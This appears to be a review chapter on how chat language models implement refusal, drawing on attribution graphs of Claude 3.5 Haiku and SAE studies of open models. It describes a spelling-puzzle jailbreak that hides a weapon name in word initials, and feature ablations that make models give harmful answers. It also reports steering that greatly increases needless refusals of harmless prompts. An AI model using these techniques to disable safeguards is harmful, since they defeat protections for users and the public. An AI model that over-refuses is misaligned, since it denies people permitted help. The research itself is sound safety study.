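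Template tokens were also important here. Forty per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on them. Using the chat model's activations only at the template tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific features.

The crosscoder does not settle the dispute with Galichin and colleagues, however. Minder and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that is now active in different places. This may not matter much for tracing a refusal, because in either case the relevant features are those active in the chat model on chat prompts. Tools trained on other text are likely to miss or blur some of these features.

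### Which tools safety researchers used in 2026

Some safety research still uses the older tools. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) studies how safety behaviour and language identity are entangled. It applies the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on pretraining text, directly to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It justifies this by citing the transfer result of Kissane and colleagues and DeepMind's similar check on the same model. Those checks support the claim that the SAEs reconstruct the chat model's activations well on average, but they don't establish whether the SAEs contain clean features for refusal. The general-text SAE did badly on refusal in the Qwen experiment.

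*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also used the 2024 SAEs for its Gemma models, although its Llama SAEs came from instruction-tuned versions. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), which examines refusals of biosecurity requests, also relied on the first Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2. The project included a model from the newer Gemma 4 family, for which Google had not yet released any such tools, so the researchers had to train their own SAE.

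## How Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a dangerous request

Lindsey and colleagues studied refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone, but it refuses to advertise the two together, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. A weapon's name might be enough to make a model refuse, but neither "bleach" nor "ammonia" triggers this refusal by itself, so the model has to combine them with something it has learned about household chemicals.

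### From two cleaning products to the word "I"

An attribution graph explains a single token, so the researchers needed one that could represent the decision to refuse. They traced the graph back from "I" because Anthropic trained Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize".

The graph starts with features for the words in the request, such as "ammonia" and "cleaning", and with features for text in the form of a conversation between a human and an assistant. The word features lead to a group of features for the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia. This group also covers related household products such as vinegar, so it seems to represent a known hazard rather than one pair of words.

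The danger features then activate more general "harmful request" features, which activate features for situations in which the assistant should refuse. These activate features that make "I" more likely as the first word of a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy.

Haiku also has features for an assistant warning a user, but on this prompt the conversation and refusal features suppress them. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's training pushed the model so strongly towards its standard apology that it leaves out a warning that would otherwise be appropriate. If so, training made this reply less useful, since a person who asks for this advertisement may not know about the gas.

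### Suppressing one step at a time

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model and recorded the most likely reply.

| Features suppressed | Effect on the refusal | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The refusal and warning features weaken | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | The immediate refusal disappears, but the knowledge of the danger remains | Closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
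| Human and assistant conversation | The standard refusal disappears and no longer holds back the warning | An immediate warning |

Haiku still gives a late warning in the first row because the researchers suppressed the danger features on the user's request but not on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Haiku's own reply. The model could therefore detect the danger again from what it had just written.

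In the second row, Haiku without the "harmful request" features still wrote about the danger but no longer refused, so representing something as dangerous and treating a request as harmful are at least partly separate steps. Removing only the refusal direction would probably not reveal this, because it changes only the last step.

This evidence is stronger because Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, which left them less room to fit their explanation to the results. The replies also differ in ways that the graph explains, whereas general damage to the model would probably have produced nonsense. However, the evidence comes from one prompt with one reply per intervention, and the researchers pushed the features below zero rather than just removing them.

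### What the attention heads contribute

The words "bleach" and "ammonia" are at different positions, so attention has to bring them together. The graph holds this step fixed and therefore can't explain it. Later work on the same model suggests what such a graph can miss. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

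Haiku still represented which answer was right, since a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 per cent of cases. The problem was in the attention heads that normally carry the right answer forward. How much a head attends to an earlier position depends on how well a query vector from the current position matches a key vector from the earlier one. Normally, features for "this needs a multiple-choice answer" on the query side match the "correct answer" features on the key side.

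Adding the harmful statement activated another feature on the query side. Goel and colleagues call it "refuse and redirect" because in ordinary text it is active when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacts negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side, which reduces the head's attention to the correct option. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Weakening the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent.

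With two options, 48 per cent is about what guessing would give. A model that reliably picked the wrong answer to withhold the right one would score far lower. The figure fits better with the attention patterns Goel and colleagues saw, in which the two options received similar attention and the wrong one often received slightly more.

The account is incomplete. Strengthening the "harm detection" feature on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but weakening it on the correct answer didn't reliably restore accuracy. Parts of the activations that the features don't reproduce also interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers don't yet understand. However, they found similar interactions when users asked for a medical diagnosis or for help with fraud, so the mechanism may not be limited to multiple-choice questions. Because the mechanism works by changing attention patterns,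 a standard attribution graph would not explain it, and the bleach graph may be missing a similar step.

### Refusal features that recur across requests

A graph of one refusal doesn't show whether the same features matter in other refusals. Researchers can also look beyond a single prompt by calculating connections between transcoder features from the weights alone.

However, the raw weights are misleading because, with 30 million features, many directions overlap by accident, and two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used target-weighted expected residual attribution, which averages the influence of one feature on another over many texts and gives more weight to texts in which the receiving feature is strongly active. This excludes pairs that are never active together.

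The researchers started from a general "harmful request" feature and followed these weights backwards to features for particular kinds of harm, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals. These features are not specific to conversations with an assistant. The researchers also followed the weights forwards and found refusal features deeper in the model.

As a check, the researchers built attribution graphs for 200 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a dataset of diverse harmful requests, and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were also strongly connected to each other in the prompt-independent weights.

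This is the best evidence that the later part of the bleach graph reflects something general. The result averages all 200 graphs, so it doesn't depend on selecting the ones that were easy to read. But the influence scores describe the graphs rather than the original model, and a flaw in the transcoder could affect both measures because both come from it. Suppressing the recurring features across all 200 prompts would be a stronger test.

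The recurring features fall into several loose groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier, in line with research that describes refusal as a cone of directions.

### Where the "harmful request" features came from

Features for particular harms, such as the one for backdoors in computer systems, are active mostly on text like pretraining data. The "harmful request" features receive input from these features and are active mostly in conversations where a human asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate.

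Lindsey and colleagues infer from this pattern that the model learns many separate concepts of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to new, more general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal. They see a further hint of this in the fact that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. That hint is weaker than it looks, because the Qwen experiment showed that an SAE trained on general text can represent refusal poorly even when the model refuses well. The lack of refusal features may therefore reflect the dictionary's training data more than when the model learned to refuse.

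Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. Goel and colleagues report that the base version of Haiku answered all 129 multiple-choice questions correctly despite the harmful statements. This suggests that fine-tuning created the link between harm and withholding, though they leave open whether the mechanism already existed in the base model and only spread to new contexts.

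*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that fine-tuning open models often just strengthened existing circuits. This surprised the researchers, who had thought refusal was a new capability. In one model, the refusal directions transferred less well between the base and chat versions, which suggests a larger change. The limited effect of base-model directions in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* also suggests a larger change.

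Work outside Anthropic gives some support to the part of this history about specific concepts, which seem to feed into refusal in other models too. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a prompt about hugging on which a "sexual content" feature had the most influence on whether the model refused. Fine-tuning probably creates the general features in some models and strengthens earlier ones in others, and graphs of the finished Haiku can't show which happened in that model.

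### Declining for lack of knowledge

Chat models also decline harmless requests when they don't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues made up the name Michael Batkin and asked Haiku which sport he plays. Without the chat format, Haiku completes a similar sentence with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person.

The graph for this apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with an assistant activate this group directly, so the model appears to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names further activate the group, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. A separate path from sports features makes the model more likely to name a sport, but its effect is too weak to override the apology.

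When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features. Both suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Haiku declines the question about Batkin because the "can't answer" features are active by default and nothing in the question suppresses them. The bleach case works the opposite way, with Haiku refusing because the request activates features for a danger.

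The interventions mostly agree with this account. Without intervention, Haiku began its reply about Batkin with a refusal 99.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, that fell to 9 per cent, and "Chess" became the most likely answer. When they activated the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question, a refusal became the most likely reply, at 54 per cent, but "Basketball" still had a probability of 34 per cent.

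Suppressing the "unknown name" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a sport, as expected, but activating them on the Jordan question did not make it decline. Even at twenty times the reference level, "Basketball" still had a probability of 99 per cent, and stronger activation broke the model before it produced a refusal. The interventions generally needed strengths far above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism. That seems right, because if the "unknown name" features were a main cause of declining, activating them should make Haiku decline more easily.

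The circuit may also explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. In this case, recognising the person seems to have led the model to respond as if it knew the answer.

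### The same question in small open models

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looks for a similar structure in three small chat models. The study compares refusals with confabulations (confident wrong answers) on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. A linear probe on the activations just before the reply predicted which of the two the model would give. It beat the best prediction from the question's text alone by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but the margin for Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise.

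Steering Qwen and Gemma along a single direction made every reply open like a refusal. But in Qwen, only about a third of these replies became refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the opening words without steering the activations produced the same share of refusals. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins and to have little bearing on whether the model declines.

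This matters for the Haiku graphs because they start from the first word of the reply. If an opening "I" could begin any kind of reply, a graph of that word would explain very little. This is less of a concern in the bleach case, where the interventions changed the content of the whole reply.

Kazei found no single feature for confabulation in Qwen, and suggests that a confabulation is the model's default attempt at an answer with the fact missing. This is nearly the opposite of Haiku, which declines by default. Qwen's behaviour fits Kazei's suggestion. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mention a year. It never refused questions about obscure older facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals appear to depend on the date rather than on an unfamiliar name.

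Small models may still have a circuit like Haiku's. Kazei cites earlier work on Gemma 2, which found that features for known entities suppress refusals there too. Training may explain much of the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, while Kazei notes that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step.

### How often the graphs work and how stable they are

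Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs succeed on about a quarter of prompts. This figure is their own judgement of a tool they built, not a measured accuracy. They call their published cases a biased sample, and they ran the validation experiments only on cases that already interested them. For the other three-quarters of prompts, it would be a mistake to treat the lack of a visible problem as reassurance. They write that finding nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because their method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

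When a graph works, according to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within an hour or two, though validation can take longer. This speed doesn't show whether the graph would look much the same after a small change to the features or with a newly trained dictionary.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tests this on very small models with TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score and keep only the *k* highest. Suppose *k* is 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention raises the third score by 0.2, that feature jumps from zero to 3.1 and the feature at 3.0 drops to zero. A standard attribution graph predicts neither change, because it includes only the features that were active before the intervention and holds that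 set fixed.

Li calls the distance between a feature's score and the point at which it would become active or inactive its margin, and proposes a "margin graph" that makes the selection again. For a feature *j* with activation $a_j$ before the intervention and a predicted change in score of $\delta_j$, the standard graph predicts

$$a_j' = \begin{cases} a_j + \delta_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ was already active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

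The margin graph instead adds the predicted changes to the scores *s* of all features, active or not, and keeps the *k* highest positive results:

$$a' = \text{TopK}(s + \delta)$$

In five public pairs of SAEs, each covering two successive layers, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In the main comparison, on a model with 70 million parameters, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. The margin graph's error was 0.121.

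The margin graph predicted the features better, but it did worse when Li used both graphs to predict how an intervention would change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activations than the model actually made, so some of the instability comes from the SAE rather than the model.

The graphs also depend on the training run. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers with different random starting values and transferred graphs from one to another. Much of a graph was lost when each SAE kept only its own active features, and the lost part was on features just below the cutoff. So two teams could draw noticeably different graphs of the same model without either making a mistake.

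It is hard to tell how much of this applies to Haiku. Anthropic's transcoder doesn't fix the number of active features. Each feature has its own threshold, but it still jumps from zero when it crosses that threshold, so some of the same trouble is likely. In an SAE without such jumps, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5 per cent of the change, compared with 73 to 84 per cent in the public TopK SAEs. This objection doesn't affect the replies in the bleach experiment, because they came from running the original model. The exact list of features in the graph is less certain, as is any claim that a feature played no part because it was inactive.

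## Refusal features in open chat models

Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that recurred across Haiku's refusals, but they didn't suppress those features on all 200 prompts to see whether the refusals would stop. Researchers can run that kind of test on open models, whose weights are public. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) used 861 harmful prompts to look for the SAE features that refusal depends on in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

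The researchers tested causation by removing sets of features. If a model then answered a request it would otherwise refuse, the refusal depended on something in the removed set. They used a separate classifier, trained to recognise harmful answers, to check whether the model had really complied. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have been less reliable, because a reply can lack those phrases and still be a refusal or gibberish.

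### Narrowing down the candidates

An SAE has too many features to test every combination, so the first stage of the search used the refusal direction as a guide. For each prompt, the researchers listed the features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, and lengthened the list until removing every feature on it produced a harmful answer. The resulting list includes at least one feature that the refusal depends on, along with many unnecessary ones.

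In the second stage, the researchers shortened the list by testing the candidates in small groups. They kept a group only if it clearly affected the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of an apology. Measuring this probability takes much less compute than generating and grading a full reply after every trial. They repeated the process with different randomly chosen groups and kept only the features that survived each time.

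Removing the surviving features produced harmful answers on 70 per cent of the prompts for Llama and 33 per cent for Gemma. The paper gives the baselines, with no features removed, as 71 for Llama and 4 for Gemma, without a unit. These are presumably numbers of prompts, since a baseline of 71 per cent would mean that the removal had not increased harmful answers in Llama. The control experiment supports this reading, because Llama gave no harmful answers and Gemma gave five when the researchers removed the same number of active features at random.

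Across all prompts, the surviving sets contained 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. These totals don't show how many features a single refusal depends on. Part of the difference between the models comes from the search. Llama's candidate lists had to stay short because it soon produced broken text as they grew, while Gemma's could be much longer.

Some of the features' labels concern harm or violence, but most concern programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the labels may reflect the texts used to generate them, or that the features may encode general grammatical structure. For Gemma, another reason could be that the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs were not trained on chat data. The researchers also sorted Llama's features into types of harm by the prompts that activated them. When three people sorted a sample using the labels and example texts, their majority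 judgement matched the researchers' category in only 13 per cent of cases. The interventions therefore identify features that matter for refusal but reveal little about what those features represent.

### Backup features

Prakash and colleagues then checked whether the surviving features were active on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. In Llama, 77 of the 110 had an activation of zero, as did 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. When the researchers removed only the active features instead of all of them, the number of prompts with harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 for Llama and from about 280 to 103 for Gemma, even though setting a feature to zero should do nothing if it is already at zero.

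Some features become active only when others are suppressed. Suppose feature A normally supports a refusal and feature B is inactive. Removing A activates B, which keeps the refusal going, so the model complies only if the researcher removes both. Prakash and colleagues call this a hydra effect, a term from earlier work on how language models compensate for damage.

Backup features make attribution graphs harder to test. If feature B promotes refusal only when feature A is suppressed, B is inactive in the original run and would be missing from the graph. A researcher who suppressed A and saw the model still refuse might wrongly conclude that A had played no part in the original refusal.

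However, it isn't clear what these features back up. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on system tokens, which format the conversation, and about 97 per cent of those did so on the token that marks the start of the text. In these models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so a feature that becomes active on the first token can't be a second detector of harm in the user's request. More likely, the intervention changed the first token, and that change then affected later positions. In Gemma, the features became active on a wider range of tokens, with 16 per cent of the activity on the first token.

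The features may still influence refusal. When the researchers strengthened them at the first token and asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma called meditation potentially harmful. At higher strengths it called meditation illegal and refused to answer. Llama produced only some odd repetitions of "no".

The third stage of the search looks for more features that interact with those already found. The researchers trained a factorization machine, a model that takes pairs of inputs into account, on feature activations from harmful and harmless prompts:

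$$\hat{y}(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Here *x* lists the activations, and each feature *i* has a weight *w* and a short vector *v*. The last term lets two features count for more or less together than separately. Features with similar vectors interact with other features in similar ways, so the researchers added those whose vectors resembled those of the second-stage features.

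This produced sets totalling 556 features for Llama and 2,702 for Gemma. Removing them led to harmful answers on 57 per cent of prompts in Llama and 31 per cent in Gemma, slightly less often than before, which Prakash and colleagues attribute to the loss of the backup features. Removing only the newly added features was enough to stop the refusal in 330 of 372 cases in Llama, but for only 8 prompts in Gemma. At least in Llama, then, no single set of features can be called the cause of a refusal, because different sets can each be enough to stop it.

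Prakash and colleagues also conclude that refusal features interact in a fundamentally nonlinear way. Their evidence is that a linear probe's top-ranked features produced harmful answers on only 101 prompts in Llama. This comparison is biased against the probe, because the factorization machine's features were chosen for their similarity to features already known to matter. The backup features are better evidence of nonlinear interaction.

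### The cost of strengthening refusal

If removing features weakens refusal, strengthening one might make a model safer. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They collected features that were active while the model refused one dangerous request, then tested which ones increased refusals of other harmful prompts. They held the most effective feature at each of two high values. For comparison, they instead instructed the model to consider safety before responding.

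| Measure | Unchanged model | Moderate steering | Strong steering | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

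Strong steering made Phi-3 Mini refuse far more harmful prompts, but the model also refused two-thirds of harmless ones and lost almost half its score on general knowledge. The safety instruction blocked multi-turn jailbreaks slightly better than strong steering, with almost no loss of ability, but it was much less effective on single harmful prompts.

The steered model's test scores were lower because it answered more questions incorrectly, even in mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of it refusing a test question. On the multiple-choice test, it became strongly biased towards option C.

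To test whether refusal features were unusually closely tied to general ability, the researchers repeated the experiment with a feature for Western philosophy. Strengthening it also lowered the scores, sometimes by more than strengthening the refusal feature had, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage seems to come from holding any feature at an unnaturally high value, whatever it represents. A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off, with refusals of harmful prompts rising from 60 to 80 per cent while the general knowledge score fell from 68 to 59 per cent.

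*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) applied a similar method to the chat models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-4B, steering raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 41 to 55 per cent and of harmless ones from 4 to 31 per cent. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, needless refusals rose from 3 to 52 per cent. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same pattern with smaller increases.

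Steering therefore again causes needless refusals, although the stated aim of He and colleagues was to make the model refuse every request, harmful or not. By that standard, the steering only partly succeeded. Their main results include no test of general ability under steering, so we can't tell from them whether steering reduces it here too. There is some reason for concern, because steering with a random feature cut refusals of harmful prompts to almost zero. He and colleagues take this as a sign that random steering disrupts the model's behaviour in general.

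The loss of ability also varies between models, at least when researchers remove refusal rather than strengthen it. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that a broad removal of the refusal direction lowered Phi-4-Mini's score on the general-knowledge test by 22 points, but lowered the scores of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model by less than 2 points each. A narrower intervention reduced the loss in Phi-4-Mini to 2 points. The loss seems to depend at least as much on how much else an intervention changes as on whether it targets refusal.

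### One direction, a cone or many features

Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal off or on with a single direction, while Prakash and colleagues needed dozens or thousands of features. Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Sufficient" here means that adding the direction is enough to cause refusals, though other directions could also be enough.

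Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found such directions, according to the summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Several independent directions can each mediate refusal, and together they form what Wollschläger and colleagues call a concept cone. A cone contains every mixture of its basis directions *b* in which no weight is negative:

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i\, b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

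On this account, the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is one of many that would work, and averaging over many harmful prompts is just a convenient way to find it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* studies refusal broadly, including cases where a question lacks information or asks for something the model can't do. It computes a separate direction in Gemma 2 9B for each of 11 categories. Most pairs of directions have a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some are almost perpendicular. These figures may overstate the similarity, because most of the directions are computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts, which tends to make them more alike.

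However, steering along any of the 11 directions changed the model's refusal rate by almost the same amount. At the strengths reported for Gemma, it refused at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts in every case. That alone would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since no difference can appear once a model refuses nearly everything, but the paper describes a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The style of the refusals did differ. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it wasn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

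In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14 per cent of refusals across a pool of all categories, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of the categories stopped 81 per cent. Removing the mixed direction stopped 87 per cent in Qwen and 70 per cent in Llama. The paper concludes that the categories share a substantial component that no single category captures well. But it also reports that removing a general safety direction made refusals of unsafe requests collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the same removal stopping only 2 per cent of refusals across Gemma's pool.

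Its SAE analysis suggests that the shared component might consist of a small core of features that distinguish refused from answered prompts in many categories. A longer tail of features does so in only one or a few. The core includes features for harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation, while the tail includes features for legal disclaimers and short statements of not understanding.

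Some arithmetic shows how quite different features can have the same effect on refusal. Take two invented features in a space with only two dimensions. The first dimension is the refusal direction and the second affects only the style of the reply:

$$d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad d_2 = (0.6,\ -0.8)$$

The cosine similarity of these features is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so they point in quite different directions. But adding either one to the model's activations shifts the activations by 0.6 along the refusal direction. If the later layers use only that component to determine whether the model refuses, both features make a refusal equally likely and differ only in their effect on its phrasing. Their average is (0.6, 0), which lies exactly along the refusal direction. A researcher who averages over many prompts will therefore find the part the features share, and removing that part weakens both.

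Siu and colleagues examined the attention and MLP outputs that come before the layer where the refusal direction is most effective. Removing the direction from 28 to 48 per cent of these components achieved 88 to 101 per cent of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. Attention made the largest individual contributions to the direction, and a few MLPs in Qwen had outputs that opposed it.

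Siu and colleagues also found that about half of the residual stream's dimensions carry most of the effect, but individual components write strongly to different dimensions. The pattern in the refusal direction appears only when the model adds their outputs together. To check the components they had identified, the researchers intervened on all the others. This had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi but produced 35 per cent of the full effect in Qwen, so refusal is spread more widely in Qwen.

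This study can't settle whether refusal depends on one direction or many, because it starts from a single direction and makes no claim about others. It does show that a single direction can have more than one source. Work by Lee and colleagues, cited in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), also suggests this by tracing SAE features earlier in the model that activate the refusal direction.

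The evidence favours many features whose effects partly converge, which would explain why a single direction is enough to control refusal. The cone shows that more than one direction works, but it doesn't show which of them the model uses on a particular prompt.

### A decision or the wording of an apology

The methods for finding refusal features rely heavily on the words of a refusal. O'Brien et al. and He et al. started with features that were active while a model was refusing, and Prakash et al. used the probability of "I". A feature found this way could represent the decision to refuse, only the wording of apologies, or the harm in the request, which some studies find models encode separately from refusal.

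Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why activations alone can't show which features cause a behaviour. A discovery score measures how closely a feature's activation tracks some behaviour, for example by correlation. Suppose a decision feature and an apology feature always have the same activation, but the model's output depends only on the apology feature. Both features get the same score, yet removing the decision feature doesn't change the output. More generally, two models could behave identically on every natural prompt and still respond differently to an intervention that pushes their activations outside the range natural prompts produce.

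Guo and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the effect of the intervention itself:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\, \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here *H* is the model's activations, Δ is the intervention's change to them, and the gradient ∇*F* measures how sensitive the output is to small changes. The result is averaged over prompts. Gradient estimates correctly predicted whether removing a single feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. The probe looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. It also read only the last token, so it missed features active elsewhere.

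None of the 11 tasks in this study involved refusal; they included naming capitals, finding antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. But Prakash and colleagues report a consistent result for refusal. When they selected features only by the number of tokens each was active on, removing those features produced harmful answers on at most 10 per cent of prompts in Gemma and 7 per cent in Llama. The gradient estimate was off by more than half for most features at five times their highest observed activation, so it may be a poor guide to strong steering.

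The studies of refusal avoid the main problem that Guo and colleagues identify, because they then tested their features by intervening. But a successful intervention doesn't show what a feature represents. A chat model continues from its own first words, so a feature that controls only the opening apology could still determine whether the rest of the reply is a refusal. Removing this feature might lead the model to begin differently and then answer the request, so the feature would pass the causal test even though it represented only wording.

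To separate the effect of a refusal feature from that of refusal wording, researchers have to change the wording independently of the feature. Kazei did this in Qwen3-1.7B and found that refusal-like openings became real refusals only about a third of the time, whether they were forced or produced by steering. Kazei also compared three ways of finding a refusal direction: a linear probe, an SAE feature and direct optimisation. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet steering along any of them turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals. The related SAE features concerned apologies, official-sounding language and hedging, which also suggests that the direction controls wording.

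In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, when the steering vector was larger than the activation vector itself, 87 per cent of the replies that opened like refusals went on to refuse, compared with 30 to 40 per cent under weaker steering. The prompts were all questions the models couldn't answer, so safety refusals may work differently. A similar test for a harmful request would strengthen a refusal feature while forcing the reply to open with something other than an apology. If the model still declined, the feature would have to affect more than the opening words.

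## A spelling-puzzle jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Refusal features can prevent a harmful answer only if they activate before the model begins to give it. Lindsey and colleagues examined a jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they activated about a sentence too late.

The prompt was a spelling puzzle containing a phrase of unrelated words whose initials spell the name of a weapon. The name appeared nowhere in the prompt. Haiku was asked to put the initials together and explain, without reasoning first, how to make the weapon. It wrote the name, began to give instructions in the next sentence, and then said in a new sentence that it couldn't provide details. The jailbreak's partial success made it convenient to study, because the researchers could build graphs for the words on either side of the point where Haiku changed course.

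They compared it with a direct request for the same instructions, which Haiku refuses from the first word. The important step in the graph for that refusal is where features for the weapon combine with the word "make" to activate features for making the weapon. These activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, which, together with the conversation features, lead to the "harmful request" and refusal features seen in the bleach case.

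### Spelling a word without representing it

Haiku's reply began with the weapon's name, but the attribution graph suggests that Haiku had not solved the puzzle internally before it started writing. Features for each word in the phrase combine with features for taking initials, and together they promote outputs that have the right letter in the right place. Lindsey and colleagues found that these letter features contributed separately to the output, and they found no feature that combined the letters into the concept of the weapon.

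For example, suppose the initials in a harmless puzzle spell "CARD", and each letter adds 2 to the score of every output that has that letter in the right position. "CARD" scores 8, "CART" scores 6 and "CORN" scores 4, so the model writes "CARD" even though the calculation doesn't involve the word's meaning. If the features for the last letter fail, "CARD" and "CART" tie at 6.

Something similar seems to have happened in Haiku. One group of letter features did not support the correct output, which surprised the researchers. Haiku almost always got the first three letters right, but had about a 10 per cent chance of going wrong after that. It would be unlikely to make this kind of mistake if it had already represented the weapon and was just writing down its name.

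The acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues has a similar layout. To complete the acronym of an invented National Digital Analytics Group, the model used a separate path for each of the last three words, and each path promoted one letter in its position. Unlike in the jailbreak, these paths also met in a feature for writing the whole acronym.

On this account, Haiku didn't refuse at the start because the concept that would have triggered a refusal had not yet formed. But the evidence is only that the concept is missing from a graph, and the error nodes could hide a representation of the word that the transcoder never learned. Some features that seem related to harmful requests or refusals were also weakly active before the reply began. Two were at about 2 per cent of their level on the direct request, and a less specific refusal feature reached 30 per cent.

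### The word and the request stay apart

Writing the name made it part of Haiku's input, so the puzzle no longer hid anything. Haiku still began an explanation by restating the request. The graphs for these next few words show mostly copying and simple grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal.

An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, so it doesn't show why the refusal features failed to respond. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for features active on the weapon's name that might be related to harm or refusal. They found two plausible candidates, whose activations there were about 30 and 10 per cent of their maximum on the direct request.

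According to the researchers, Haiku had not yet combined the two parts of the request. It had active features for the weapon and for a user asking how to do something, but the features for making the weapon were inactive on the weapon's name. They became active a few words later, when Haiku restated the request. In the direct request, "make" comes just before the weapon's name. In the puzzle, the name appears only in the reply, so attention has to carry the request forward to the name, and this step seems to have failed.

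To test this explanation, the researchers activated one of the "making the weapon" features on the weapon's name. At ten times the level it later reached in the restatement, the feature activated the "harmful request" features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. The researchers also tried features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts, over a range of strengths. These raised the probability of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to 6 per cent at most, though they could make Haiku refuse before the next sentence.

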